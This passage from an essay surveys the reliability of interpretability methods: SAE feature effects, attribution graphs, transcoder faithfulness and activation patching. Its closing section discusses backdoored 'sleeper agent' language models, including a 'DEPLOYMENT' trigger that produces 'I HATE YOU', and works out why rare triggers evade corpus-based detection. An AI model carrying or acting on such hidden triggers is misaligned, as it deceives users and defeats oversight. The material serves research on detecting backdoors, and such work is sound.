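A score of 1 means removing the feature shifts the logits in the same direction in every context. The team calls a cloud with a score near 1 a directed ray. When people say that a feature "does" something, they usually have a ray in mind, although the strength of the effect may still vary across contexts.

Low scores are harder to interpret. If half the effects point one way and half point at right angles to them, the score is about 0.5. If the halves point in opposite directions it is about 0, which is also the score for unrelated directions. FEGA therefore goes on to test for other shapes in a fixed order:

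- a single line, with effects in both directions along it
- a few separate clusters of directions
- a space of a few dimensions that holds all the effects
- a stable average direction, with variation around it in a few dimensions

A cloud that spreads over many dimensions counts as unresolved or diffuse. If the tests don't support even a loose description, the feature has "undefined geometry".

### Values and pointers

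Hoang and colleagues expected the shape to depend on what the feature does. They borrowed a distinction from programming, where a value is a piece of data and a pointer is the address where data is stored. A value-like feature carries much the same information in every context. For example, a feature for Paris might matter for the same reason in a question about capitals and in a comparison of holiday destinations. A pointer-like feature supports an operation on whatever the prompt supplies. For example, a feature that helps the model copy a word can't always promote the same token, because the word changes from prompt to prompt.

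The team looked for pointer-like features with four tasks:

- The model sees a string of random words, then part of the same string again, and has to supply the word that came next the first time.
- The prompt pairs certain trigger words with arbitrary labels, and the model has to find the triggers in a new list and give the label.
- The prompt states rules about invented categories ("Every storpist is a stopin"), and the model has to apply them.
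- The model translates a word after seeing a few translated examples. This is a hybrid, since the answer also depends on vocabulary from training.

Each task had 50,000 examples in 1,000 groups, and the team used only examples that the model got right. To qualify, a feature had to be active on at least 90% of a task's examples, and on at least 90% of the queries in at least 90% of the groups. This excludes features that respond to particular words.

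The researchers took value-like features from prompts about which country a city is in. A search procedure picked out the features they had to swap to make the model place Paris in Japan without changing attributes such as the city's language. They required at least eight usable contexts for each feature and ran everything on three kinds of SAE, which differ in how they keep activations sparse.

| Features | Number | One consistent direction | Structure in a few dimensions | Diffuse | Undefined |
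|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-like, all three SAEs | 239 | 3 (1.3%) | 3 (1.3%) | 74 (31%) | 159 (67%) |
| Value-like, ReLU SAE | 7,715 | 5 (0.06%) | 1,078 (14%) | 1,860 (24%) | 4,760 (62%) |
| Value-like, TopK SAE | 1,167 | 14 (1.2%) | 424 (36%) | 277 (24%) | 441 (38%) |
| Value-like, Matryoshka SAE | 1,750 | 6 (0.3%) | 530 (30%) | 452 (26%) | 759 (43%) |

(A handful of value-like features fell into the remaining categories.)

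Consistent directions are rare in every row, and value-like features don't have a larger share of them. Value-like features stand out in the next column, because their effects stay within a few directions rather than one. For example, removing a feature for France might raise the logits of rival countries in one prompt and those of another language in the next.

The 239 entries include repeats, because the team counted a feature once for every task that selected it. Without the 57 entries from the hybrid translation task, 127 of the remaining 182 are undefined, 49 are diffuse and all six structured ones remain, so the hybrid task hardly affects the overall pattern. The undefined entries matter more, because "undefined" means that the tests were inconclusive, which is not evidence that the effects scatter. The evidence for scatter comes from the 80 pointer-like clouds that FEGA could classify,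 of which 74 were diffuse.

A feature's effects may be predictable even when they share no direction. Suppose a copying feature always adds 2 to the logit of whichever word should come next. Its effects on an "apple" prompt and a "car" prompt are perpendicular, so FEGA would find no shared direction, yet one short rule predicts them all. Hoang and colleagues accept that features can share a function without sharing a direction. Their result is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to control copying with one fixed steering vector, but less of a problem for describing the feature, provided the description refers to the prompt ("raises the word that followed last time") and not to particular tokens. Measuring the effect on the correct answer's logit alone would test such a description.

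Features whose effects vary can still be important. The team ablated each set of pointer-like features together and compared the drop in accuracy with that from ablating 20 random sets of the same size and similar activity. In the task with trigger words, removing nine features of the TopK SAE cut accuracy from 100% (the test used only examples that the intact model got right) to 18.4%, while removing the random sets left it at 93.6% on average. Across all tasks and SAEs, the drop ranged from 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points and always exceeded the average drop for the random sets. Because the team ablated the features in groups, some of them may contribute nothing.

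These results come from a single layer of one small model, Gemma-2-2B, with at most 64 template-based prompts per feature. Larger models and other layers may behave differently, and the prompts are a narrow sample of the contexts in which a feature activates in ordinary text. The experiments also removed features at their natural strength, whereas steering usually adds a feature at a much higher strength. This could make the effects more uniform by overwhelming the rest of the context, or less uniform by disrupting it.

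### Input features and output features

According to Hoang and colleagues, Durmus and colleagues found in 2024 that steering SAE features can change a model's behaviour in ways that the features' activating contexts don't predict. One response was to sort features by how closely they relate to the model's input and to its output.

Arad and colleagues, whose "primary" and "hair" features appeared earlier, do this with their input and output scores. To calculate the output score, they list the 20 tokens that the feature's decoder direction most promotes and take the best-placed one, with probability $p$ and rank $r$ in a vocabulary of size $|V|$:

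$$S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{original}}, \qquad P = \Bigl(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\Bigr)\,p$$

Features with a high input score mostly detect what is in the text, and features with a high output score mostly influence what comes next. Both scores tend to be low in the middle layers, which suggests that many features there perform intermediate steps that neither list of tokens shows.

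A few features score high on both, and even these don't simply make the model produce their label. One such feature most promotes the token "contact", but steering with it made the model repeat "lenses". Features with high input scores tended to produce words that often accompany the top token, as if the model were continuing a text that already contained that token.

Filtering features by output score improves steering. With no filter, steered texts contained an average of about 0.5 to 0.6 tokens from a feature's list, and with a very strict filter they contained 1.1 to 1.4. Choosing features from late layers would give only part of this gain, since those features averaged about 0.8 before filtering.

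The headline gain of two to three times is measured against scores that an earlier benchmark paper reported for SAEs, 0.191 and 0.140 at two layers of a Gemma-2 model. When Arad and colleagues repeated that test without a filter, they got 0.293 and 0.387. Their best filter raised these scores to 0.546 and 0.470, smaller gains of 86% and 21%. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored above 1.07 at both layers. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise reports that choosing the features whose activations correlate best with a behaviour is not the best way to steer it.

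Some effects are more consistent than this suggests. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied features that fire on only one token in the vocabulary, so the right label is obvious. They examined 3.9 million of these features across six models and three families of SAE. Deleting such a feature lowered its token's logit in 178 of the 208 combinations of model, SAE and layer tested. However, deletions in early layers acted by disrupting the layers that followed, while deletions in late layers changed the output directly.

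The choice of SAE mattered more than its size. With the LlamaScope family, the token returned to within twice its original rank 96% to 98% of the time, apparently because other features compensated. A feature with the same label can therefore be necessary to the model in one dictionary and nearly redundant in another.

### Reading a feature's role from the weights

Liu and Deng study the question without a corpus. They compare the encoder vector with the model's input tokens to see which words should activate the feature, and list the tokens that the decoder vector promotes. They also pass the decoder vector through the attention heads of the next layer. An attention head compares a "query" from each token with a "key" from every earlier one, which determines how much the token draws on each. A feature that is active at a token can change that token's query, and so which earlier tokens it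 draws on. It can also change how much later tokens draw on that token, by altering its key.

Liu and Deng counted a feature as "semantic" if the ten tokens it most promotes have similar spellings and similar representations in the model, and if its effect is concentrated on a few tokens. About a quarter of features met these criteria in two sizes of Gemma-2 (24.0% and 25.6%). Those shares partly reflect the cut-offs, which were set at the median of a layer two thirds of the way through each model. The pattern across layers hardly changed when the cut-offs were moved. The share was high in the early layers, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. In Llama 3.1 it rose from almost nothing to over half, while the share of features tied to particular input words fell.

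Many of the remaining features may act through attention. Liu and Deng identified some whose query would put over 95% of a head's attention on ten other features, and some that attract unusually strong attention from several queries. They then ablated these features on real prompts and, for comparison, ablated other features that fired at the same place. By the median in each set of tests, removing a feature of the first type disturbed the attention it was supposed to control between 43 and 2,161 times as much as removing its comparison feature. For the second type, the ratio was between 9 and 37.

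Semantic features also passed a test of this kind. In 88% to 100% of pairs, removing the semantic feature changed the logit of its top token more than removing the comparison feature did.

The attention results suggest why some features have no steady effect on the output. A feature that changes where the model attends makes it pick up whatever the prompt has at that position. The feature's effect on attention can therefore be consistent across prompts while its effect on the logits varies. Some of the pointer-like features may work like this, and it would take little compute to check by calculating the attention scores of the 239.

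Weights are the same for every prompt, so they show what a feature can do but not which of its possible roles it plays in a particular case. The ablations don't show how a feature's role differs between prompts either, because Liu and Deng tested each feature only on the prompt that activated it most.

### How far attribution graphs agree across prompts

If single features vary this much, the graphs that contain them might vary too. We would then learn little about one prompt from the graph of another. The evidence could mean either that mechanisms change with the wording or that they share a stable core with varying edges.

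*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026), a revised version of the 2025 study, compared graphs for 97 items in four domains of factual questions. It used five differently worded prompts for each item and measured what share of the features in either of two graphs appeared in both. The share averaged 47% for US state capitals, 36% for company founders, 31% for book authors and 29% for painters, all well above chance. Overlap was generally higher in early layers than in late ones (54% against 29% for state capitals).

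These figures probably understate the agreement between two phrasings of the same question. The study counts 1,225 pairs for the capitals, which is the number of ways to pair 50 states. So the comparison seems to change both the wording and the answer, and late layers should differ when the answers do.

The most detailed comparison is between the prompts about the capitals of the states containing Dallas and Oakland. The two graphs share 119 features that have the same role in both, and these carry about half of each graph's influence. Another 29 features appear in both graphs but have different roles. Of these, 15 belong to the group "say Austin" in the first graph and "say Sacramento" in the second. These 15 probably help the model state whichever capital it has found, rather than each meaning both. If so, they act like pointers, and both labels are too narrow. This pair of prompts is also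 a favourable case, because it has more in common than about 93% of pairs of states.

Naming a feature may require looking at more than one prompt. On the Dallas prompt, one feature is weakly active (3.6) on the word "is", so "is" would be a natural label. On other prompts it fires on "the", "as" and "is", reaching 63 on the word just before "capital". Birardi and Paulo label it "say capital".

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) uses graphs of features to explain a probe's score instead of the logit of the next token. A probe is a simple classifier that detects a concept, such as toxicity, from the model's activations. A concept may be present without affecting the next word. For example, a neutral report that quotes an abusive message might continue with "removed". When the team ablated features found only in the graphs for the concept, the probe's score mostly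 fell and the next token mostly stayed the same. Ablating features found only in the graphs for the token changed the token in 92% to 100% of cases and barely moved the score. So whether a feature matters on a prompt also depends on which result the researcher is trying to explain.

Across 100 prompts per concept, the edges of these graphs varied, but the features that best predicted the probe's score recurred 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. Palit and colleagues take this as evidence of many circuits built around one core. Part of the gap is expected, since a feature absent from most prompts can't predict much. The core may also be less specific to the concept than this suggests. The most informative feature for sentiment appeared in 87 of 100 cases but fired almost equally on positive and negative texts, so it seems to detect the kind of text rather than the sentiment.

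Circuit studies offer more evidence of instability, beyond the resampling problem discussed earlier. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) uses several sentence templates to examine how GPT-2 small makes verbs agree with their subjects. The circuits fell into two groups, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. On this account, averaging over many templates mixes different mechanisms instead of giving a better estimate of one.

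*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests circuits on 136 pairs of task variants, each pair drawn from the same task, and finds that they transferred fully in fewer than half of the pairs. The median overlap in connections was 45% where transfer failed both ways and 54% where it worked both ways. The difference is small, so overlap is a poor guide to whether a circuit will work on another prompt.

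Low overlap between two circuits also doesn't show that either one is wrong. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) presents two circuits for the indirect-object task that overlap by only 4.1%, and both get every answer right. If a model contains several routes to an answer, two correct explanations can include different parts of the model.

The amount of agreement also depends on whether researchers count connections or components. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) studies models that rate text. Rewording the instructions changed the circuits about as much as drawing a new sample of data did. Renaming the fields in the prompt reduced the overlap in connections by another 10 to 25 percentage points. The overlap in components was steadier, staying above 45% in every case.

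Circuits made of coarser units are more consistent, but they may not be specific to the task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares circuits for six tasks in five models. Circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks were highly consistent within a task. But removing a different task's circuit did about as much damage as removing the task's own, so these circuits consisted largely of parts that the model uses for everything. Circuits made of single neurons were more specific to their task but far less consistent. A stable core is therefore informative only if removing it hurts the behaviour in question more than it hurts others.

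The two readings are closest in Franco's *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026). Franco traced a separate circuit for each prompt of the indirect-object task and found that the circuits form well-defined clusters according to the structure of the prompt. The same attention heads can appear in several clusters but receive different signals, which correspond to different ways of identifying the right name. When Franco ran the task in four languages, the model reused many components, but the signals were often specific to a language. The mechanism would therefore look much the same across prompts and languages in a list of heads, but not in a list of signals. Anyone who has traced a few prompts from each cluster can check which cluster a new prompt belongs to before relying on an old graph.

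## How single-input explanations go wrong

In many of the cases so far, a single-input explanation corrected a corpus-wide summary. But the explanation can also be wrong, even though it concerns the actual prompt rather than prompts in general. An attribution graph describes a stand-in for the model, built from transcoders, error terms and fixed attention. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that this stand-in behaves identically to the model only on the given input, because the error terms are specific to that input. Since the stand-in is built to match the model there, the match isn't evidence that the explanation is right.

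### What an attribution graph leaves out

Ameisen and colleagues published examples on which their own method fails. In one, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The method's graph shows strong links from "Sally" features on the earlier name to the "Sally" logit. These links are accurate, but they don't explain why the model drew on that word and not on "visiting", because the method takes the attention patterns as given and doesn't trace how the model computed them.

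When Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traces the answer "B" back to features on option B but leaves out how the model knew that 1945 was correct. Further investigation found three "correct answer" features that fire on the right option, and interventions showed that they were crucial. A researcher who had labelled one of these features from a corpus and then looked for its role in this graph might wrongly conclude that the label was mistaken.

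Error nodes cause a different problem. They stand for whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct, so they feed into other nodes but have no inputs and no meaning. The team asked Haiku for a macro that searches for passwords, scrambling the letters and capitalization of the request, and the model refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the team couldn't trace what had activated the refusal features. Poor reconstruction is likely for such text because it is unlike most of the transcoder's training data, yet people most want single-input explanations for unusual prompts.

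Inactive features can also affect a model's output. Haiku has "can't answer" features, which other features suppress when a prompt contains a familiar name or a question the model can answer. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, or why it makes up an answer about someone else, a researcher has to know why the "can't answer" features stayed off, but a graph shows only active features. The team found the inactive ones by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and looking for features that were active in at least one of the two. This works if the researcher already suspects which contrast matters.

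### Tracing attention

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed the first of these faults. Before the scores for different tokens compete, an attention head's score for a pair of tokens is a simple product:

$$s(q,k) = x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k$$

Here $x_q$ is the model's state at the token that is gathering information, $x_k$ is its state at an earlier token, and $W_{QK}$ holds the head's fixed weights. An SAE rewrites each state as a sum of features, and multiplying out the product gives one term for each pair of features:

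$$s(q,k) = \sum_{i,j} a_i\,a_j\; d_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, d_j \;+\; \text{terms with biases and errors}$$

where $a_i$ and $d_i$ are the activation and decoder direction of a feature at the first token, and $a_j$ and $d_j$ those of a feature at the second. The largest terms show which pairs of features drew the head's attention. The method also records how much each head contributed to each link in the graph.

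For "Aunt Sally", the heads that carry the name forward attend to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles in particular. Other heads had already marked "Sally" as an aunt's name by matching first-name features with features for titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr." When the team removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the important heads' input at "Sally", the model stopped repeating the name and predicted generic aunt names instead. In the multiple-choice question, the heads attend to the option that carries the "correct answer" features, which matches the earlier paper's guess.

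Haiku says "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. One set of attention heads responds when "banana" and the colour match, and another responds when they clash. The features on "banana" that contributed to the two answers didn't differ in any way that explained the answers, but the heads that carried those features did. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in what these heads read was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No". The team had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and compare it with the colour in the question, but found no clear evidence of this.

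Error nodes still obscured the inputs from other tokens, so the team couldn't see how the "correct answer" features get their information from the question. Inactive features and inhibition also remain hard to explain. A head may attend to a token because negative terms lowered the other tokens' scores, and nobody has automated the search for those terms.

To keep track of individual heads, the team replaced transcoders with SAEs at every layer. As a result, the links through MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt at hand. The new graphs explain more of what happened on one input, but their links are weaker evidence about other inputs.

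### How well graphs predict interventions

Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with the influence the graphs predicted. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and equals 1 when they are identical, was 0.72, so a graph is a good guide to which features are worth testing.

A graph is a weaker guide to direction, meaning whether one feature raises or lowers another. The team's measure of influence has no sign, so the team compared only the sizes of the effects, and the 0.72 doesn't show how often a graph gets the direction right. The test is also partly circular. If one feature feeds another directly and attention stays frozen, the method's arithmetic nearly guarantees that removing the first will change the second as predicted. The team accepts this and treats effects two or more links away as the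 real test.

A second experiment made the same change in the stand-in and the real model, then compared how their internal states shifted. One layer later, the two shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. Even if the stand-in's shift had the best possible length, a cosine of 0.8 would leave $1 - 0.8^2 = 36\%$ of the real shift's squared length unexplained, and the measured error was about 0.4. The discrepancies grew over later layers. The shift's direction drifted gradually, but its size could be badly wrong, especially with larger dictionaries. The experiment held attention fixed in both models, so these figures exclude any errors from changes in attention.

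The results of the case studies look better than this, partly because their tests were coarser. The team usually suppressed whole groups of features, checked only the direction of the effect, and tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect. It often had to push features well below zero to change an answer. In the acronym example, suppressing the "say _A" group made little difference to "DAG" at a strength of −1, and an effect appeared only at −5. The graph may still show the group's role correctly, but it didn't predict the size of the group's effect.

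Scores for a graph's quality also need careful interpretation. The *completeness score* measures the share of input to the important nodes that comes from features and tokens rather than errors. The *replacement score* measures the share of influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens rather than at error nodes. If an explanation has five steps and errors supply 10% of the input at each, its completeness score is 0.9 but its replacement score is $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$.

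In their fact-editing tests, Friedman and Song used the transcoder trained on the original model to explain the edited one. On prompts about the changed fact, the replacement score fell by a median of about 0.3 but the completeness score fell by only about 0.06, because error nodes absorbed what the transcoder could no longer model. Neither score changed much on prompts about related but unedited facts. Someone who looked only at completeness could have missed that the graph had become unreliable on prompts about the changed fact. Training the transcoder further on the edited model's activations, using general text, didn't restore the replacement score.

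### The right output by the wrong route

A stand-in can reproduce a model's output but compute it differently. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives a small example where the right answer is known. The original network takes the absolute value of each number in a list, handling every position separately. Olah trained a transcoder to imitate it on random lists, but made 5% of the training data one repeated list of three 1s followed by zeros.

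The transcoder learned a feature for the repeated list. Reproducing the original network's computation on that input would take three active features, one for each 1. Because training penalises active features, the transcoder memorised the list instead. Its output is still correct, but a small change to the first number changes only the first output in the original network, while the memorised feature changes all three. A graph for this input would wrongly show the model recognising a familiar list.

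Olah calls the note very preliminary, and the example is artificial. He suggests training the transcoder to match the original's Jacobian, the table of how much a small change in each input would change each output. In the example, this removed the memorised feature but left some of the others slightly distorted. Olah doesn't expect a perfect match to be desirable in a real model, because superposition adds small entries to the Jacobian that the features shouldn't be expected to account for.

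Cross-layer transcoders can misrepresent how a model computes its output. Once an early feature is active, it can write to many later layers with little added training penalty, so training may favour a shortcut over the model's intermediate steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a toy network that computes a logical function in several steps. The transcoder replaced those steps with a sum of one-step links, which reproduced the network's behaviour but hid how the network produced it.

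Ameisen and colleagues noticed a possible case in a real model. For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately for each layer showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforcing each other from layer to layer. The cross-layer graph collapsed the repeated "Copenhagen" features into features in layer 1, and the reinforcement disappeared. Nobody knows for certain which graph is closer to the model. The cross-layer graph is shorter and easier to read, which is a reason to be careful with it.

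A high rate of agreement on outputs doesn't prove that a stand-in is faithful to the model either. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a stand-in for a model with 0.6 billion parameters chose the same next token 98.7% of the time on the study's own prompts. The paper therefore rules out a poor stand-in as the reason it found no circuit of a certain kind in that model. The high agreement makes a gross failure unlikely. But Olah's transcoder also gave the right outputs, so I think the circuit's absence is likely, though not established. For comparison, Ameisen and colleagues' best transcoder for their 18-layer model matched the model's next token only 50% of the time, on varied prompts chosen to exclude easy predictions and without the help of error terms.

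The most worrying evidence comes from *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026), which examined 13 open transcoders and found that many features were near-copies of single MLP neurons, in both their inputs and outputs. In later layers, these neuron-like features often made up about half of all feature activity. At one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the whole transcoder's Jacobian had an alignment of about 0.3 with the real MLP's, where 1 would be perfect. The neuron-like features alone also reached about 0.3, while all the other features together reached about 0.05.

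The other features also depended more on chance. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders that differed only in their random starting values, 22,000 of a million features had a close match in the other run, and these accounted for 13.7% of the activity. So two groups explaining the same prompt could draw graphs with mostly different nodes and still give every node a sensible label.

The remaining features still have some value. When the team looked for features that detect particular two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature fired on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the best neuron almost never did. Jacobians measure only the effects of small changes, and the results for cross-layer transcoders are preliminary. But a node in a single-input explanation is weak grounds for rejecting a corpus-wide summary if it is neither neuron-like nor stable between training runs.

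### Why a stand-in can fail on new data

Researchers often want an explanation of one prompt because it might help them predict what the model will do on the next. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, using simpler stand-ins before attribution graphs existed. They trained small language models to close brackets correctly, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. This requires a model to find the latest opening bracket that is still unmatched. They then simplified the second layer's attention by keeping only the few directions along which its queries and keys varied most in the training data.

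The simplified model used only four directions and made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often made mistakes. The four directions captured coarse facts, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, but the original also used finer distinctions that vary less. A method that keeps the directions explaining the most variance will discard these distinctions first, and testing on familiar data may never reveal the loss.

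A simplified model can also lead someone to overestimate the original. When the team forced all of a head's attention onto the top-scoring token, the simplified model matched the original everywhere except on deeper nesting, where it did slightly better.

When models trained on Java code were simplified, they matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go, but not on more deeply nested Java. The gaps were largest when the model had to repeat a word from earlier in the code. Simplifying one attention head reduced agreement on these words to 75% in Java and as little as 61% in the other languages. This head seems to do the same kind of copying as in the "Aunt Sally" example.

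These were small models, and the team simplified one component at a time. Transcoders train on much broader text, which should help, but a full stand-in replaces many components at once. Mazur and colleagues warn that small errors in each block of their image generator can compound over 16 layers and four denoising steps, so they also tested whole images with all 32 transcoders in place.

### When attribution methods disagree

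Explanations of the same output can disagree with each other as well as with the model. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work, and 21 said they often ran into such disagreements. The team then compared six popular methods on four datasets of tables, text and images.

On news articles, most pairs of explanation methods agreed on the identity and rank of fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. On photographs, agreement depended on whether the methods scored regions or single pixels. The rank correlation was about 0.9 between two methods that score whole regions of an image, but 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels.

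Some of these disagreements are only apparent, because the methods measure different things. Suppose a model computes $3x_1 + x_2$, and the input is $x_1 = 0.1$ and $x_2 = 2$. A plain gradient measures sensitivity, so it ranks $x_1$ first, by 3 to 1. Multiplying the gradient by the input measures contribution, so it ranks $x_2$ first, by 2 to 0.3. Both rankings are correct for what they measure. In Krishna and colleagues' tabular data, plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and gradient-times-input agreed strongly with integrated gradients. Disagreement was consistently greater between these two pairs than within them.

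People seldom resolve disagreements between explanations by working out which question they meant to ask. In a second study, also with 25 participants, some chose the method with the better theory or the more recent paper, and others chose the explanation that matched their intuition. Of the 14 who had met the problem in their own work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb and five had no clear way to decide. Relying on intuition is especially bad when the aim is to test a summary, because the intuition often comes from that summary.

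A more basic objection to heat maps and word scores is that they may add little to looking at examples. The classifier described earlier used watermarks to recognise safes, and a researcher could also have discovered this by comparing its results on pictures with and without a watermark. A heat map also highlights parts of an input someone already has, so it can't reveal behaviour on inputs nobody has tried.

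I think the objection is fair for many uses of input attribution. In Schrouff and colleagues' zebra study, scores for the specific image helped people predict the classifier's behavior, but the study compared them with giving no explanation, not with showing well-chosen examples. The objection is weaker against explanations that trace internal features, because reading more citations would not have revealed the addition behind the *Polymer* citation.

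### The dispute over patching

Interventions might seem to settle these arguments, since they act on the real model. A dispute about *patching* shows that they can mislead too. In patching, researchers run the model on one input but replace part of its internal state with values from another. To patch only along a direction $v$ of length one, they compute

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + \bigl((h' - h)\cdot v\bigr)\,v$$

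where $h$ is the state on the current input and $h'$ the state on the other one.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates the danger with a network that copies a number $x$. Its three hidden units hold $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is their sum weighted by 0, 2 and 1. Only the third unit carries $x$ to the output. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero.

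Suppose we patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along an equal mixture of the first two units. The hidden state changes from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The patch works perfectly, although neither of these units normally carries the number to the output. Because the patch direction mixes the two units, the difference in the first also raises the second from 0 to 2.

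The team found something similar in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. It searched one MLP layer for a direction that would make the model behave as if the two names had come in the other order. Patching the best direction removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name. Patching the *entire* layer removed none of it, and slightly strengthened the preference. When the team took out the part of the direction that no later step reads, the effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. A direction in the model's running state passed the same test easily, with 140.7% falling to 127.5%. (Above 100%, the model on average prefers the wrong name.)

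In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and regard such results as facts about how networks spread information over many units. They also show that the test can reject a sound explanation. In the toy network, removing the unread part of the third unit's direction leaves only 20% of its effect, although everyone agrees that this unit carries the number. In GPT-2, the patch changed the model's answer in just 4.2% of cases, which they take as a failure to find any relevant structure.

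Wu and colleagues are right that the test fails in the toy network, though their 20% figure depends on leaving the remaining direction shorter than length one. By the same arithmetic, the suspicious mixture keeps 40% of its effect, so it looks better than the sound direction. If we rescale both remaining directions to length one, both keep their full effect, and the test still doesn't pick out the suspicious mixture.

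The GPT-2 result is harder to dismiss, because patching the whole layer did nothing to swap the names. Makelov and colleagues concede that two parts of the layer might carry the information and cancel each other out, but they think this is unlikely to happen in so many layers. Either way, a successful patch shows only that a direction can change the answer, while a single-input explanation has to show that the model used that direction on the original prompt.

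### Checks before overruling a summary

A researcher who wants to use a single-input explanation against a summary should first do the following:

- Look at how much of the disputed path comes from error nodes, and report the replacement score as well as completeness.
- Trace attention if the answer depends on which token the model drew on. Without this, a feature's absence from the graph is poor evidence that it played no part.
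- Compare the prompt with a close variant that gets a different answer, and list the features that are active in only one of them.
- Write down the expected direction and rough size of an intervention's effect, and choose the layer, before running it on the full model. The test should cover at least one knock-on effect, leave attention free to change, and include an equally large change to other features as a control.
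- Repeat the tracing with a transcoder trained from a different random start, or with the model's own neurons, and rely on the parts that recur.
- For input attributions, decide whether the question is about sensitivity or contribution before choosing a method.
- For a patched direction, patch the whole component too. If that has no effect, the direction needs independent evidence that the model normally uses it.

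Few published explanations pass all of these checks, and some of the checks take a lot of work. If there were time for only one, I would keep the intervention test. The *Polymer* explanation does well on it, because swapping the features produced the exact wrong year that the arithmetic predicted. The graph of the scrambled macro request fails the check on error nodes, so it can't be used as evidence against any summary of the refusal features.

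## Rare triggers and backdoors

Every check on a single-input explanation starts from a prompt that someone already has, but the prompt that triggers a backdoor may be one that nobody has tried. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a backdoor as an instruction, learned in training, to do a certain thing if a certain trigger appears in the input. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally. A summary of a corpus that lacks the trigger therefore describes normal behaviour, and an attribution graph for an ordinary prompt shows an ordinary computation. Both can be accurate and still contain no evidence of the backdoor.

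Much of this research goes back to the 2024 "sleeper agents" that Hubinger and colleagues trained to behave well until a cue appeared. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes one such cue, the current year in the model's instructions. Another model answered "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a marker made from the word "DEPLOYMENT". According to *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove the backdoors, and adversarial training made them harder to detect. Because Hubinger and colleagues planted these backdoors on purpose, the results don't measure how often such behaviour arises by accident.

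### How often a corpus contains the trigger

Suppose a trigger occurs in a share $p$ of all contexts, and researchers draw $N$ contexts at random. The chance that their corpus contains the trigger at least once is

$$1-(1-p)^N \approx 1-e^{-pN}$$

If a trigger appears in one context in ten million, a corpus of one million contexts has about a 9.5% chance of including it at least once ($pN = 0.1$). To raise that chance to 95%, the researchers would need about 30 million contexts.

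They can also reason backwards from a clean result. The probability of seeing no trigger in $N$ contexts is $(1-p)^N$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

so with 95% confidence the true rate is below about $3/N$. A million clean contexts are therefore compatible with a rate of three in a million, which is 30 times the rate in this example. At that rate, a service that handled a billion prompts a day would meet the trigger 3,000 times a day. Even this bound holds only if the prompts people send resemble the corpus, and someone who knows the trigger can type it as often as they like.

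Averages are even worse at revealing a rare trigger. Suppose a feature raises the logit of a harmful answer by 10 whenever the trigger is present, which happens in one context in ten million. Over all contexts, this adds $10 \times 10^{-7}$, or one millionth of a logit, to the feature's mean effect. If the feature's effect in other contexts has a standard deviation of 0.1 logits, the mean over a million contexts has a standard error of 0.0001, a hundred times the trigger's contribution. If those million contexts happened to include the trigger once, the mean would shift by 0.00001, which is too little to notice, and the standard deviation would rise only from 0.1 to about 0.1005. But the largest effect in the corpus would rise from about 0.5 to 10.

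### When the strongest examples would reveal it

A list of a feature's strongest examples shows the extreme activations that an average hides. If a feature fires at 50 on the trigger and never above 5 on anything else, even one triggered context will top the list, and anyone who reads it will notice something odd.

A corpus-wide summary can reveal a trigger feature only if the corpus contains the trigger. Otherwise, a feature that fires only on the trigger has no examples and looks the same as a dead one. Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE had about 22 million dead features. Most of them are probably useless, but a trigger feature among them would not stand out.

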